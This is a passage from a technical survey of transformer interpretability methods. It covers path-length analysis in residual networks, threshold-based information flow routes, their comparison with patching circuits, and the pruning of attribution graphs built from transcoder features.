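| 11 or 12 | 77% | 0.00002% |

The mean path length, weighted by contribution, is 12 × 0.2 = 2.4, compared with 11.1 when every path counts equally. Paths of length two or less carry 56% of the contribution but are only about 4 in 10 billion of the paths.

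The total contribution peaks at length two because, beyond that, the number of paths grows too slowly to make up for the lower weight of each path. If the 12 heads in a layer divide their 0.2 evenly, each has a share of 1/60, compared with 0.8 for skipping the layer, so going through a head instead of skipping makes a path's weight 48 times smaller. There are 144 times as many paths of length one as of length zero, and 66 times as many of length two as of length one. Both ratios are above 48, so the total rises. There are only 40 times as many paths of length three as of length two, so the total starts to fall.

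These results depend heavily on the assumed 80%. With the 50% that attention rollout assigns to the residual connection, the mean length would be 6, and paths of length two or less would carry only 2% of the contribution. With 90%, the mean would be 1.2 and those paths would carry 89%. *LT2* (2026) studies transformers that run the same layers repeatedly. Using a simplified model of the residual connection, it gives 0.9 to 0.99 as typical of trained models. At 0.99, 89% of the contribution would skip every layer.

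Longer paths also contribute more in deeper models. With 32 layers and an 80% residual share, the mean path length is 6.4, and paths of length two or less carry only 3% of the contribution. Counting MLPs as components would lengthen the paths further.

A large contribution can also be unimportant for the answer. The paths of length zero depend only on the last token's embedding, so they can't carry information from the rest of the prompt.

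### Short paths in image networks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, made a similar comparison for networks that classify images. These networks are chains of modules, each of which adds its output to a running total. With three modules, the input y₀ becomes

y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

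Veit and colleagues call this the unravelled view, in which n modules give 2ⁿ paths.

Deleting modules from a trained network, without retraining it, tests whether the paths depend on one another. In VGG, an image network without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 110 layers arranged in 54 modules, deleting one module had no noticeable effect unless it was one of the few that shrink the image. The error rose smoothly as the order of the modules was shuffled more.

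A possible explanation from the unravelled view is that deleting a layer of VGG breaks its only path, while deleting a module from the residual network leaves half of its paths intact. Deleting modules also removes a larger share of the long paths than of the short ones. After 10 of the 54 modules are deleted, 34% of the paths of length 5 remain, 8% of those of length 11 and 0.04% of those of length 27. These deletions raised the error substantially, from about 6% for the full network to around 20%.

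They then measured how much gradient, the signal used in training, travels along paths of each length. For a path of length k, they ran the whole network forward, then sent the gradient back through k randomly chosen modules and around the rest. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially as k increased. They multiplied the average gradient size at each length by the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 modules. These paths make up only 0.45% of the total and are shorter than the average path, which goes through 27 modules.

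An 80% residual share over 54 modules would produce almost the same result, with 97% of the contribution on lengths 5 to 17. The agreement may be a coincidence, since a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a change, not how much of the output came from a path. Adding up gradient sizes also ignores their directions, so the total, like the traffic scores for attribution graphs, includes effects that may cancel.

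As a check, Veit and colleagues trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active in each batch, which centred the path lengths on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full model, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The network could therefore learn without long paths, but a network trained in the usual way may still use them when it makes a prediction.

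### Paths and interactions

The unravelled view describes the network's structure exactly, but not its output. Modules such as MLPs are nonlinear, so their outputs don't split by source. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) notes that the number of terms in the unrolled output grows only linearly with depth, and that the full 2ⁿ-way split works for linear networks. The gradient still splits into exponentially many paths, which is why Veit and colleagues could measure it one path at a time.

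*On residual network depth* (Dherin and Munn, 2025) approximates the nonlinear case with a series. Each module's output is multiplied by a number λ, which serves the same purpose as z, so terms with λᵏ involve k modules acting in sequence. A term for two modules applies the derivative of the later one to the output of the earlier one, and longer terms need higher derivatives. The number of terms grows so fast with depth that the output can explode unless normalisation or a small λ limits it. Setting λ to 1/n for a network of n modules made training stable, but values closer to 1/√n gave better test accuracy. The larger value gives long paths more weight, which hints that they can be useful.

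Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, found more direct evidence against an account based only on short paths. They studied two image networks, ResNet-18 with 8 modules and ResNet-34 with 16, and ran them with every possible combination of modules switched on. They then calculated what each group of modules adds beyond its smaller subgroups. If v is the output with the listed modules on, the interaction of modules 1 and 2 is

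v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

These interactions add up exactly to the full output, while the sum of the reduced networks' outputs is far from it. The squared size of the interactions peaked at groups of 5 modules in ResNet-18 and 10 in ResNet-34. Both are larger than the average path lengths, which are 4 and 8 when every path counts equally. Shrinking every module's output moved the peaks towards smaller groups but also changed the predictions.

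However, part of this result may come from the measure. An interaction among k modules adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, so irregularities build up in large groups, and squaring stops opposite signs from cancelling. If all 256 outputs of ResNet-18 were unrelated random numbers, the squared size would peak at groups of 5 and 6. For ResNet-34 it would peak at 11. The observed peaks are close to these values, so they don't establish that most of the network's useful computation goes through large groups. Still, the peaks show that many modules' effects depend on one another, which a count of surviving paths doesn't reveal.

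### Why repeated attention can erase information

Dong and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect long paths to be weak. Each head averages the tokens' vectors, and the next head averages those averages. In a model with only attention, the vectors at all positions approach the same vector, leaving nothing to distinguish one token from another. They call this rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1.

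Let r measure how much the tokens' vectors differ from one another. Dong and colleagues prove that after one head,

new r ≤ c r³

where c depends on the head's weights. When the tokens are similar, the parts of the attention scores that vary between positions have a size of about r². The positions then use almost the same weights and receive almost the same average. What still differs is roughly the r² difference in weights times the r difference between tokens, which gives r³.

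If c is 1 and r starts at 0.1, the bound falls to 0.001 after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three. This collapse is guaranteed only when c and r are small enough, but Dong and colleagues observed it more widely. When they removed the skip connections from the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the differences between tokens quickly disappeared.

Skip connections prevent the collapse because the path of length zero keeps the original differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues conclude that transformers rely mainly on short paths. But the cubic rate of collapse doesn't carry over directly to the paths of a complete model. It requires each head to compute its attention weights from vectors that have already become similar, whereas heads in a model with skip connections compute them from the full residual stream, where the tokens still differ. A path can then lose these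 differences only through ordinary averaging, which doesn't happen in a head that puts all its weight on one token.

### Testing paths of one length

Dong and colleagues also tested paths directly in three small transformers, each trained on a different task. The first memorised a random yes-or-no label for each token in 500 English sentences, the second sorted eight letters alphabetically, and the third decided which of 10 points lay on the outer boundary of the set. All three had 6 layers, with 2 heads per layer in the first two models and 3 in the third.

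One experiment tested how well the combined output of paths of a single length could do each task alone. After training, it computed the outputs of random paths of that length separately, added them up and normalised the sum. Paths of length one scored above 0.8 on memorisation, 0.6 on sorting and 0.65 on the boundary task. Long paths did little better than guessing, although the gap between short and long paths was smaller on the boundary task. The path of length zero had no useful information, probably because it can't combine tokens.

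These results support the claim that short paths are more useful on their own. They are weaker evidence that the complete model hardly uses long ones, partly because the number of paths differs so much between lengths. With 6 layers and 2 heads per layer, there are 12 paths of length one and 240 of length four. A sample of 10 paths from each length would include most of the paths of length one but only about 4% of those of length four. If the paths of length four work by adding many small effects, the sample would miss most of those effects.

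Normalising the sum also discards its size, so the test doesn't measure how much each length contributes to the model's output. Paths of one length could score well while adding almost nothing. Paths that are useless alone can also matter in combination. If the short paths give two labels scores of 5.0 and 5.1, and the long paths add 0.2 to the first, the long paths change which label scores highest, even if their output across all the tokens looks close to random. Removing every path of one length and measuring the loss of accuracy would test for this.

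The tasks may also favour short paths. Each one needs a separate answer for every token, so a vector that is the same at all positions is useless. A language model predicts the next token from the last position, where a vector shared by all positions could still carry the topic or language of the text.

### Depth in large language models

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied much larger models, mainly the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B working on school maths problems. They found that the length of each layer's update relative to the residual stream drops sharply around the middle of the model, then rises in the last few layers. By this measure, the residual share is higher in the second half, so that half should add less to the contribution-weighted path length than the first.

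They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' updates changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed them considerably. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on the layers after it, although it affected the prediction of the current token about as much. The later layers therefore seem to refine the prediction largely independently of one another.

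This suggests that paths through many of the later layers carry little, and that a typical later layer adds one step to whatever reaches it from the first half. The result doesn't show that paths within the first half are short. Skipping a layer has an advantage over measuring frozen paths, because the rest of the model then recomputes its attention weights. The main limitation is that most of the results come from 10 maths problems. Kervadec and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method, finding mostly early-layer edges in small subgraphs and more late-layer edges in larger ones.

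Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more layers for harder maths problems or for questions that require chaining several facts. They had expected this because each step of a solution depends on the previous one. They also trained linear maps to predict the internal vectors of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. But the transformer architecture doesn't rule out adaptive depth. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths did use more depth for later steps. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) also found some evidence of adaptive depth on a relational reasoning task, strongest in models fine-tuned with fewer constraints.

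### What "effective depth" measures

Several recent papers measure a model's effective depth, which is not the same as path length. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, look for the layer at which a model switches from building new features to refining its prediction. They report that this layer comes at a similar relative depth in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and that neither harder tasks nor training for long reasoning moves it later.

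The position of the transition layer depends strongly on how Hu and colleagues measure it. For the 32-billion-parameter base model on school maths, it was 73% of the way through the model when measured by the direction of the updates, but 91% or 94% when measured by how closely an early prediction matched the final one. For one 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the same prediction-based measure gave layer 20 on a language task, layer 1 on school maths and layer 24 on competition maths. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. Even locating the transition layer reliably wouldn't determine the path length, because the computation before it could use many short paths or a few long ones.

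Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measure how similar the residual stream is at different layers. Their score is 1 if the stream is the same at every layer and L if the streams at all L layers are unrelated. In models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, the score was only 1.15 to 2.30.

Gahtan and colleagues show that a model can score this low while using more than one or two layers, because updates accumulate in the residual stream and make neighbouring layers look alike even if they add unrelated vectors. With unrelated updates of equal size, the score would be 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 at any depth. Fifteen of the 16 models scored lower still, largely because their updates were correlated. The scores are close to the mean path length of 2.4 in the 12-layer example only by coincidence.

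Correlated updates could fit more than one account of depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) distinguishes three accounts, in which layers build on one another's results, take small steps along a smooth course, or are similar and have errors that average out. Averaging could work with paths through one layer each, while building on earlier results needs longer paths. Measuring how much paths of each length contribute in a large language model would help distinguish these accounts, but none of these studies does so.

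Even that distribution would miss some of the depth a model uses. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the model needs two heads in sequence, but the path that copies "Sally" to the output can have length one. The early head affects only where the later head attends, so it adds nothing to the measured path length when attention is frozen.

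## Keeping edges above a threshold

Adding up influence lets us rank the parts of a graph but doesn't make the graph smaller. For 100 tokens in a 32-layer model, it still has about five million edges. The simplest way to make the graph readable is to discard every edge that scores below a threshold. Ferrando and Voita do this while working back from the output, so they only need to score edges into nodes that the search reaches. They call what remains the information flow routes of the prediction.

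### Working back from the output

The method runs the model once on the prompt and stores the vectors it computes. The search starts at the last token's final representation, just before the unembedding. It scores every edge into that node, keeps the edges that score above a threshold τ, moves to the nodes those edges come from, and repeats:

```
routes  = empty
current = {final node}
while current is not empty:
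    next = empty
    for each node y in current:
        for each edge z into y:
            if score(z, y) > τ:
                add z to routes
                add the source of z to next
    current = next
```

The search ends at the token embeddings, which have no incoming edges. Each edge's score is its proximity share, so the scores of all the edges into a node add up to 1. This means fewer than 1/τ edges into a node can pass the threshold τ, however many heads and tokens there are. Ferrando and Voita used thresholds of 0.03 and 0.04 for GPT-2 small, which allow at most 33 and 24 edges into a node, and 0.01 for Llama 2-7B, which allows at most 99. They give no rule for choosing the threshold.

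### Cutting edges head by head

Ferrando and Voita score each head separately, remove the parts that score below τ, and rescale the remaining scores so that they add up to 1 again. They then add up the scores of the heads that connect the same two tokens.

The order of these steps can decide whether a connection survives. Suppose the residual connection contributes 0.7 of a node, one head contributes 0.2 from token a, and five heads contribute 0.02 each from token b. A threshold of τ = 0.03 removes all five contributions from b, and rescaling the other two to sum to 1 gives 0.78 and 0.22. Adding up the heads first would have given b a score of 0.1, more than three times the threshold. Ferrando and Voita say they didn't notice significant differences from cutting before merging, but they give no figures.

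Rescaling scores and adding them together can only raise them, so every connection that survives the first cut also passes the test in the search. In practice, τ therefore applies to single heads. Rescaling also hides how much the cut removed, because the surviving scores add up to 1 whether it removed 2% or 60% of the node's total score.

An MLP edge passes the threshold much more easily than an attention edge, because it shares its node only with the residual connection. With τ = 0.03, the MLP edge is kept unless the residual connection supplies at least 97% of the node. Ferrando and Voita suggest that one could set separate thresholds for MLPs and attention, but they didn't try it. No fixed pair of thresholds would be equally strict for both, because a longer prompt splits a node among more attention edges, while an MLP edge always shares its node with one other edge.

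### Pruning the small example

The earlier graph with two tokens (a and b), three middle nodes (m1, m2 and m3) and an output (o) has nine edges. An edge's influence is its score multiplied by the influence of the node it enters. The table lists the edges by influence and shows which are kept at τ = 0.15.

| Edge | Score | Influence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 → o | 0.6 | 0.6 | kept |
| a → m1 | 0.9 | 0.585 | kept |
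| m2 → o | 0.3 | 0.3 | kept |
| b → m2 | 0.8 | 0.24 | kept |
| m3 → o | 0.1 | 0.1 | dropped |
| b → m1 | 0.1 | 0.065 | dropped |
| a → m2 | 0.2 | 0.06 | kept |
| b → m3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | never reached |
| m1 → m3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | never reached |

At the output, the edges from m1 and m2 pass and the edge from m3 fails. At m1, only the edge from a passes, and at m2 both edges pass. The search never reaches m3, so it drops the two edges into m3 even though each scores 0.5. Five of the nine edges survive. They form three complete paths, with weights of 0.54, 0.24 and 0.06, which account for 84% of the total path weight.

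The pruned graph keeps the edge from a to m2, which has an influence of 0.06, but drops the edge from b to m1, even though its influence is higher, at 0.065. This happens because the test is local. Like Kervadec and colleagues' best-first search, it does not account for the influence of the next node. The edge from a supplies 20% of m2, which has an influence of only 0.3, while the edge from b supplies 10% of m1, which has an influence of 0.65.

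The two influences are almost equal here, but they can differ greatly in a deeper graph. A threshold of τ = 0.03 would keep three consecutive edges that score 0.04 each, although their path has a weight of only 0.000064. It would remove a single edge straight into the output that scores 0.029, even though that edge's weight is about 450 times as large.

Pruning also changes each token's share of the influence on the output. Token a has 64.5% in the full graph but 71% of the weight left after pruning, because most of the weight removed came from b.

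### When small edges add up

A threshold can also remove many edges that are individually small but large in total. Suppose a node gets 0.6 from the residual connection and 0.01 from each of 40 attention edges. Setting τ = 0.03 removes all 40 edges, which together supply 40% of the node's total, so the pruned graph looks as if attention contributed nothing to the node.

A head that spreads its attention evenly can lose all its edges, even if it contributes substantially to a node. If it supplies a fifth of a node by averaging over 100 tokens, each of its edges scores about 0.002, which is below the lowest threshold Ferrando and Voita used. With 1,000 tokens, each edge would score about 0.0002, so a fixed τ becomes stricter as the prompt gets longer. The routes therefore favour heads that attend to a few tokens over heads that summarise the whole text.

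Methods that measure the effect of removing an edge have a similar problem. If two edges can substitute for each other, removing either one changes little, but removing both may change the answer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that existing methods for finding circuits estimate each edge's effect individually, and instead estimates the effect of disturbing several edges at once.

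### Trying a range of thresholds

Researchers can look for both problems by extracting the routes at many thresholds and recording how many edges and how much of the path total each threshold keeps. They don't need to run the model again, because the scores stay the same. The small example gives these results.

| Threshold τ | Edges kept | Share of path total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 9 | 100% |
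| From 0.1 to just below 0.2 | 5 | 84% |
| From 0.2 to just below 0.3 | 4 | 78% |
| From 0.3 to just below 0.6 | 2 | 54% |
| 0.6 or higher | 0 | 0% |

Lowering τ below 0.2 brings back the edge from a to m2 and adds 6 percentage points. Lowering it below 0.1 adds another 16. When a lower threshold brings a larger gain, the higher threshold may have kept minor edges and dropped more important ones. To check, a researcher can compute every edge's influence in the full graph with a backward sweep and look for dropped edges that rank above kept ones.

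For the node with 40 small edges, by contrast, the share kept stays at 60% for every threshold from just below 0.6 down to 0.01, then jumps to 100% when all 40 edges are included at once. Someone who stopped at 0.03 would see only the constant 60% and might conclude that the graph was stable. Recording the share removed at each node before rescaling takes almost no extra work and would show the missing 40% anywhere in that range.

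*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, similarly avoids relying on one threshold. It uses each method's scores to build circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combines the results. Information flow routes usually did better than random edges but worse than attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge.

### Agreement with patching circuits

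Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with two circuits that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small by activation patching. Wang and colleagues (2023) found the first, which performs indirect object identification, the task in the earlier example about Mary and John. According to *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), some of its main heads detect that one name appears twice, others reduce later heads' attention to that name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

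With τ = 0.03, Ferrando and Voita counted how often each head had at least one edge in the routes. The routes consisted largely of heads from the patching circuit, but also contained several other heads on nearly every prompt. To find the heads specific to the task, Ferrando and Voita repeated the count on contrasting prompts with three different names and subtracted the results. The subtraction removed the extra heads, because they were just as active when no name repeated. The comparison also showed that heads attending to the previous token, which belong to the patching circuit, were important for both kinds of prompt.

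This is encouraging evidence that large contributions often point to heads that matter, though Ferrando and Voita show the overlap only in plots and don't quantify it. The routes also explain less than the patching circuit. A head that reduces other heads' attention to "John" does so by changing their queries, and a frozen graph has no edges for queries. Such a head can enter the routes only by adding a large vector to the residual stream, so the routes may include the right heads without showing how they work together.

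The second circuit handles prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next number has to be greater than 32. Again, the heads that patching had found were among the most important in the routes, along with many others. Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who found this circuit in 2023, had used years ending in "01" in their contrasting prompts. When Ferrando and Voita did the same, the heads that were important for the original prompts stayed important. When they used "00" instead, the heads specific to the task became less important.

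Ferrando and Voita explain the "01" result by noting that the model still has to compare numbers, since "00" would be wrong. They take the difference between "01" and "00" as evidence that patching is fragile, because its results depend on the chosen contrast. The results do depend on the contrast, but their explanation of the "01" result seems incomplete. If the second year must be later than the first, 98 endings are possible after "01" and 99 after "00", so the comparison is almost the same. The model may treat round years differently for another reason, such as how the tokenizer splits them.

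The "01" result may also be consistent with the patching circuit. Ferrando and Voita compare how much a head contributes on each prompt, while patching replaces the head's output. A head that passes on "32" in one prompt and "01" in the other could contribute equally to both, so its contributions would cancel out in the subtraction. Patching its output would still give later components the wrong year and change the answer. The same could be true of the previous-token heads in the names task.

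An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the other half of Ferrando and Voita's argument, that a contrast can hide important heads. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters had to complete sentences like "Now I visit. Yesterday I also" with the past-tense verb. Patching identified two heads that favour past-tense words, but removing them barely changed the rank of the correct verb. Three other heads copied the verb regardless of its tense, and removing those lowered past-tense verbs by 142 places on average. When the contrast is between tenses, the effects of heads that act the same way on "visit" and "visited" tend to cancel out.

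Zhang and colleagues found the copying heads by checking which verbs each head promoted, not from the routes alone. The routes showed that one of these heads was often active in both English and Chinese, and that one of the past-tense heads was often active only in English. Patching couldn't make this comparison because it needs matching pairs of prompts, which Chinese doesn't offer because its verbs have no tense marking. They also used τ = 0.03, and they note that the routes tend to give larger circuits with more generic components than patching does.

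For both tasks, Ferrando and Voita also found similar routes in OPT-125m, a Meta model with the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small.

### Five seconds against eight minutes

Ferrando and Voita extracted the routes for 50 prompts of the names task in 5 seconds. They compare this with the 8 minutes reported in the paper on ACDC, an automated patching method by Conmy and colleagues. By this comparison their method is 96 times faster, but the two times may have been measured on different hardware.

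The two methods also produce different results. ACDC works back from the output too, but it replaces each edge's value with the value from a contrasting prompt and removes the edge if the output barely changes. After 8 minutes, it gives one circuit for the whole task, and every edge in it has passed this test. The other method gives 50 graphs in 5 seconds, one per prompt. Their edges have large scores, but the method doesn't test their effect on the output. Counting how often each head appears in the 50 graphs gives a summary of the task, and testing that summary takes further runs of the model.

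These times don't include all of the work saved. Patching also needs someone to write contrasting prompts, which limits it to tasks where suitable ones exist, while information flow routes work on any text. Once the scores are available, changing τ takes little computation. ACDC has to search again for each new threshold, because whether it removes an edge depends on which edges it has already removed.

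Ferrando and Voita see another advantage in not intervening on the model. When researchers remove a component, later ones sometimes compensate (self-repair), which makes the removed component look less important than it was. Contribution scores avoid this problem because they are computed from the original run. For the same reason, they don't show whether the model needed a component to reach its answer.

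### The LM Transparency Tool

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) turned the method into an interactive browser program. The user enters a sentence, chooses a token position and sees the routes behind the model's prediction there. The user can also try several thresholds with a few clicks to make the graph denser or sparser.

Clicking on an attention edge shows which head contributed most to it. The program displays that head's attention weights next to its contributions, because the two may look quite different. Clicking on an MLP lists the neurons that contributed most at that step. This adds some of the detail lost by treating each MLP as a single edge, but the neurons don't affect which edges are kept.

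The program can also apply the unembedding to a vector from the middle of the model, a technique called the logit lens. This shows which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. When applied to the vector that one head or neuron adds, it shows which tokens that component promotes or suppresses. In an OPT-125m example about a war that began in 1732, the MLP in layer 10 promotes numbers greater than 32.

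Tufanov and colleagues tested the program on models with up to 30 billion parameters. It supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and users can add other models or extract the routes from Python without the interface. Tufanov and colleagues suggest using the program to find components that amplify biases, to check whether a model does arithmetic or recalls a memorised answer, and to check whether desired and undesired behaviour follow different routes, but they report no results for these uses. Because the program directs attention to components that pass the threshold, a user who never lowers it could miss a mechanism made of many small contributions.

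### Later uses and changes

The method takes little computation, so it is practical to repeat many times. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used it to follow how a model learns facts, such as which city is a country's capital. They extracted routes from 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B during training and from the finished model, then recorded which heads and MLPs appeared in those routes. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, while all 32 MLPs contributed to the answers.

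A head counted as active if it appeared in the routes often enough, so some of the growth could come from heads whose contributions rose slightly past the cut-off. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed threshold may introduce bias, but report that reasonable changes to their threshold for classifying heads didn't alter the overall trends. They also warn that treating each MLP as one unit can make MLPs look more general than they are. They couldn't check their results against patching because running it on 40 snapshots would have taken too much computation.

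They had to leave out the Pythia models, which also have many public snapshots, because Ferrando and Voita's graph needs a node between attention and the MLP, and Pythia models compute the two in parallel. This may be a limitation of the graph rather than of the scores, since the parallel outputs still add up to a single vector and one could score them all as edges into the same node.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, adapted the approach to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Information flow routes explain one token at a time, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 searches. Their method, FlashTrace, treats a whole span of output tokens as one target. For a head h and a source token j, it adds up the contributions to every target token i:

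Σᵢ aₕ(i, j) Wₕ xⱼ = (Σᵢ aₕ(i, j)) Wₕ xⱼ

The program therefore computes the transformed vector Wₕ xⱼ only once and multiplies it by the total attention weight. It then measures the result's proximity to the sum of the target vectors. This scores the span as a whole, and the score can differ from the average of its tokens' separate scores. Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace is over 130 times faster than existing methods.

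An answer depends most directly on the reasoning just before it, a problem that speed alone doesn't solve. Using another attribution method on Qwen3 8B, Pan and colleagues found that reasoning tokens received about 80% of the total score, and more than 90% when the reasoning was longer. The share of relevant prompt tokens ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%. A threshold could easily remove the prompt's small remaining direct contribution. FlashTrace uses the reasoning tokens' scores as weights for a new target, then traces that target back. Even one such extra step improved the results. Pan and colleagues stress that proximity measures how much of a token's representation reaches the target, not its causal effect, so they tested the scores separately by altering the input.

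*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) avoids the local test with FlowTracer, a method that builds a graph of attention between tokens and keeps a backbone of connections that lead to the answer, with the flow into each token matching the flow out. A connection's importance then depends on what reaches the answer, not just on its share of the next node. The method is meant to identify which tokens in a chain of reasoning should get credit when a model trains on its own answers. It requires the answer's location in the text, which makes it harder to use on open-ended writing. Its graphs may also become noisier in very long texts, and the paper suggests adapting the extraction for contexts of 16,000 tokens or more.

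## Keeping a fixed share of the total influence

A local threshold doesn't measure how much each node affects the output. Ameisen and colleagues instead rank all the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the smallest set that accounts for about 80% of the total. They then rank the remaining edges and keep enough of them to account for about 98% of the edges' influence. They developed this procedure for attribution graphs, whose nodes are mostly learned features.

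### Transcoders and error nodes

Individual MLP neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using many more units than the MLP has neurons. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

z = f(W_enc x), predicted output = W_dec z

where x is the MLP's input and f sets negative values (in some versions, small positive ones too) to zero. The entries of z are the features. Training penalises prediction errors and also penalises active features, so only a few features are active on any token, and ideally each stands for one concept. A feature takes the place of the MLP's nonlinear step, so the edge from one feature to the next never has to pass through an MLP.

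An ordinary transcoder covers one layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a model strengthens the same concept over several layers, one such feature can represent the whole chain. The average path length was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. Shorter paths are easier to follow, but they may omit steps that the model takes.

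Transcoders aren't accurate enough to replace the MLPs outright. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When it replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts.

For each prompt, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and position, as a fixed vector. With these corrections, and with attention and normalisation frozen, the substitute exactly reproduces the original output on that prompt. Each correction becomes an error node in the graph, with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to it stops there. When the model refused a scrambled request to write malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and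 colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The other nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features and the likely output tokens. Each edge is the linear effect of one node on another for that prompt.

### The pruning algorithm

The algorithm cuts nodes first and edges second:

```
A = absolute edge weights, with each node's incoming edges scaled to sum to 1
B = A + A² + A³ + …
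influence of node s = sum over outputs t of  probability(t) × B[t, s]
keep the top-ranked nodes until they hold 80% of the total influence

recompute A, B and the influences for the smaller graph
score of edge s → t = A[t, s] × influence of t
keep the top-ranked edges until they hold 98% of the total score
```

This differs from a local threshold because multiplying by the influence of t gives a low score to an edge that supplies most of the input to an unimportant node. Output tokens have no outgoing edges and therefore no influence of their own, so the algorithm uses their probabilities instead when it scores edges.

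The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published needs a few corrections. It multiplies B by the output probabilities from the wrong side, which would give every node an influence of zero. It also doesn't protect the output nodes from the first cut. Finally, the first cut drops the node that takes the running total past 80%, while the second keeps the edge that takes the total past 98%. This difference is negligible in a graph with thousands of nodes but matters in a very small one.

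Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds correspond only very roughly to the share of influence that pruning removes. One reason is that the total counts a path once for every node on it. Suppose every path goes through three features, one in each of three layers, and pruning removes features with 20% of the influence in each layer. The graph loses 20% of its path weight if the removed features all lie on the same paths, and 60% if no path contains more than one of them.

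### The small example again

In the earlier graph, the middle nodes m1, m2 and m3 have influences of 0.65, 0.3 and 0.1, which total 1.05. m1 alone has 62% of this total. m1 and m2 together have 0.95, or 90%, so they are the smallest set that reaches 80%, and we prune m3.

Without m3, the output has incoming edges of 0.6 and 0.3, which the algorithm rescales to 2/3 and 1/3. The table ranks the six remaining edges and compares them with the earlier result for a local threshold of 0.15.

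| Edge | Score | Running share | Local threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 → o | 0.667 | 33% | kept |
| a → m1 | 0.600 | 63% | kept |
| m2 → o | 0.333 | 80% | kept |
| b → m2 | 0.267 | 93% | kept |
| b → m1 | 0.067 | 97% | dropped |
| a → m2 | 0.067 | 100% | kept |

Keeping 98% of the score requires all six edges, and keeping 90% requires only the first four. The local threshold kept the edge from a to m2 and dropped the one from b to m1. No cut-off on these scores can separate those two edges, because they have the same score now that m1 no longer acts on the output through m3.

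### Which nodes to rank together

The example compared only the middle nodes and kept both tokens automatically. The published pseudocode puts every node in one list, with no exception for tokens or error nodes. That would change the result here, because m1, a and b have influences of 0.65, 0.645 and 0.355, which add up to 1.65 out of 2.05, or just over 80%. The cut would then remove m2, although it supplies 30% of the output.

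Other researchers choose different nodes to rank for pruning. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) ranks only features. Mazur and colleagues, whose image generator processes text and image in separate streams, rank each stream's input together with its features but never prune error nodes. Removing an error node would hide a gap in the explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues measure how much a pruned graph explains, they avoid this problem by counting everything they removed as error.

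Ranking nodes can also break paths. Suppose the output gets 0.75 of its input from feature f and 0.025 from each of ten other features, and all ten get their entire input from feature s. The influence of s is 0.25, ten times that of any feature it acts through. The influences of all the features add up to 1.25, so f and s alone reach 80%, and the pruned graph keeps s but none of its routes to the output. Ferrando and Voita's search can't leave this gap, because it reaches a node only through an edge it has kept.

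*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* criticises ad hoc pruning for severing paths and for ignoring inhibitory edges, which lower the value of a later node. It proposes a single threshold for the whole graph, combined with a statistical test that limits how many edges are kept by chance. The criticism about inhibitory edges would apply to an alternative that Ameisen and colleagues mention, which sets negative edges to zero, but it doesn't apply to a ranking by absolute values.

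### How much smaller the graph becomes

With the default thresholds, Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges, depending on the length of the prompt. The first cut probably accounts for most of the reduction in edges. If edges were spread evenly over all pairs of nodes, keeping a tenth of the nodes would leave a hundredth of the edges, and the second cut would only need to remove four fifths of the remaining edges. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they group similar features by hand before interpreting it.

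They put the loss at about 20% of the behaviour explained. This figure refers to completeness, the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted towards influential nodes. Completeness is a property of the graph, so the 20% doesn't measure how well the model would perform using only the pruned graph.

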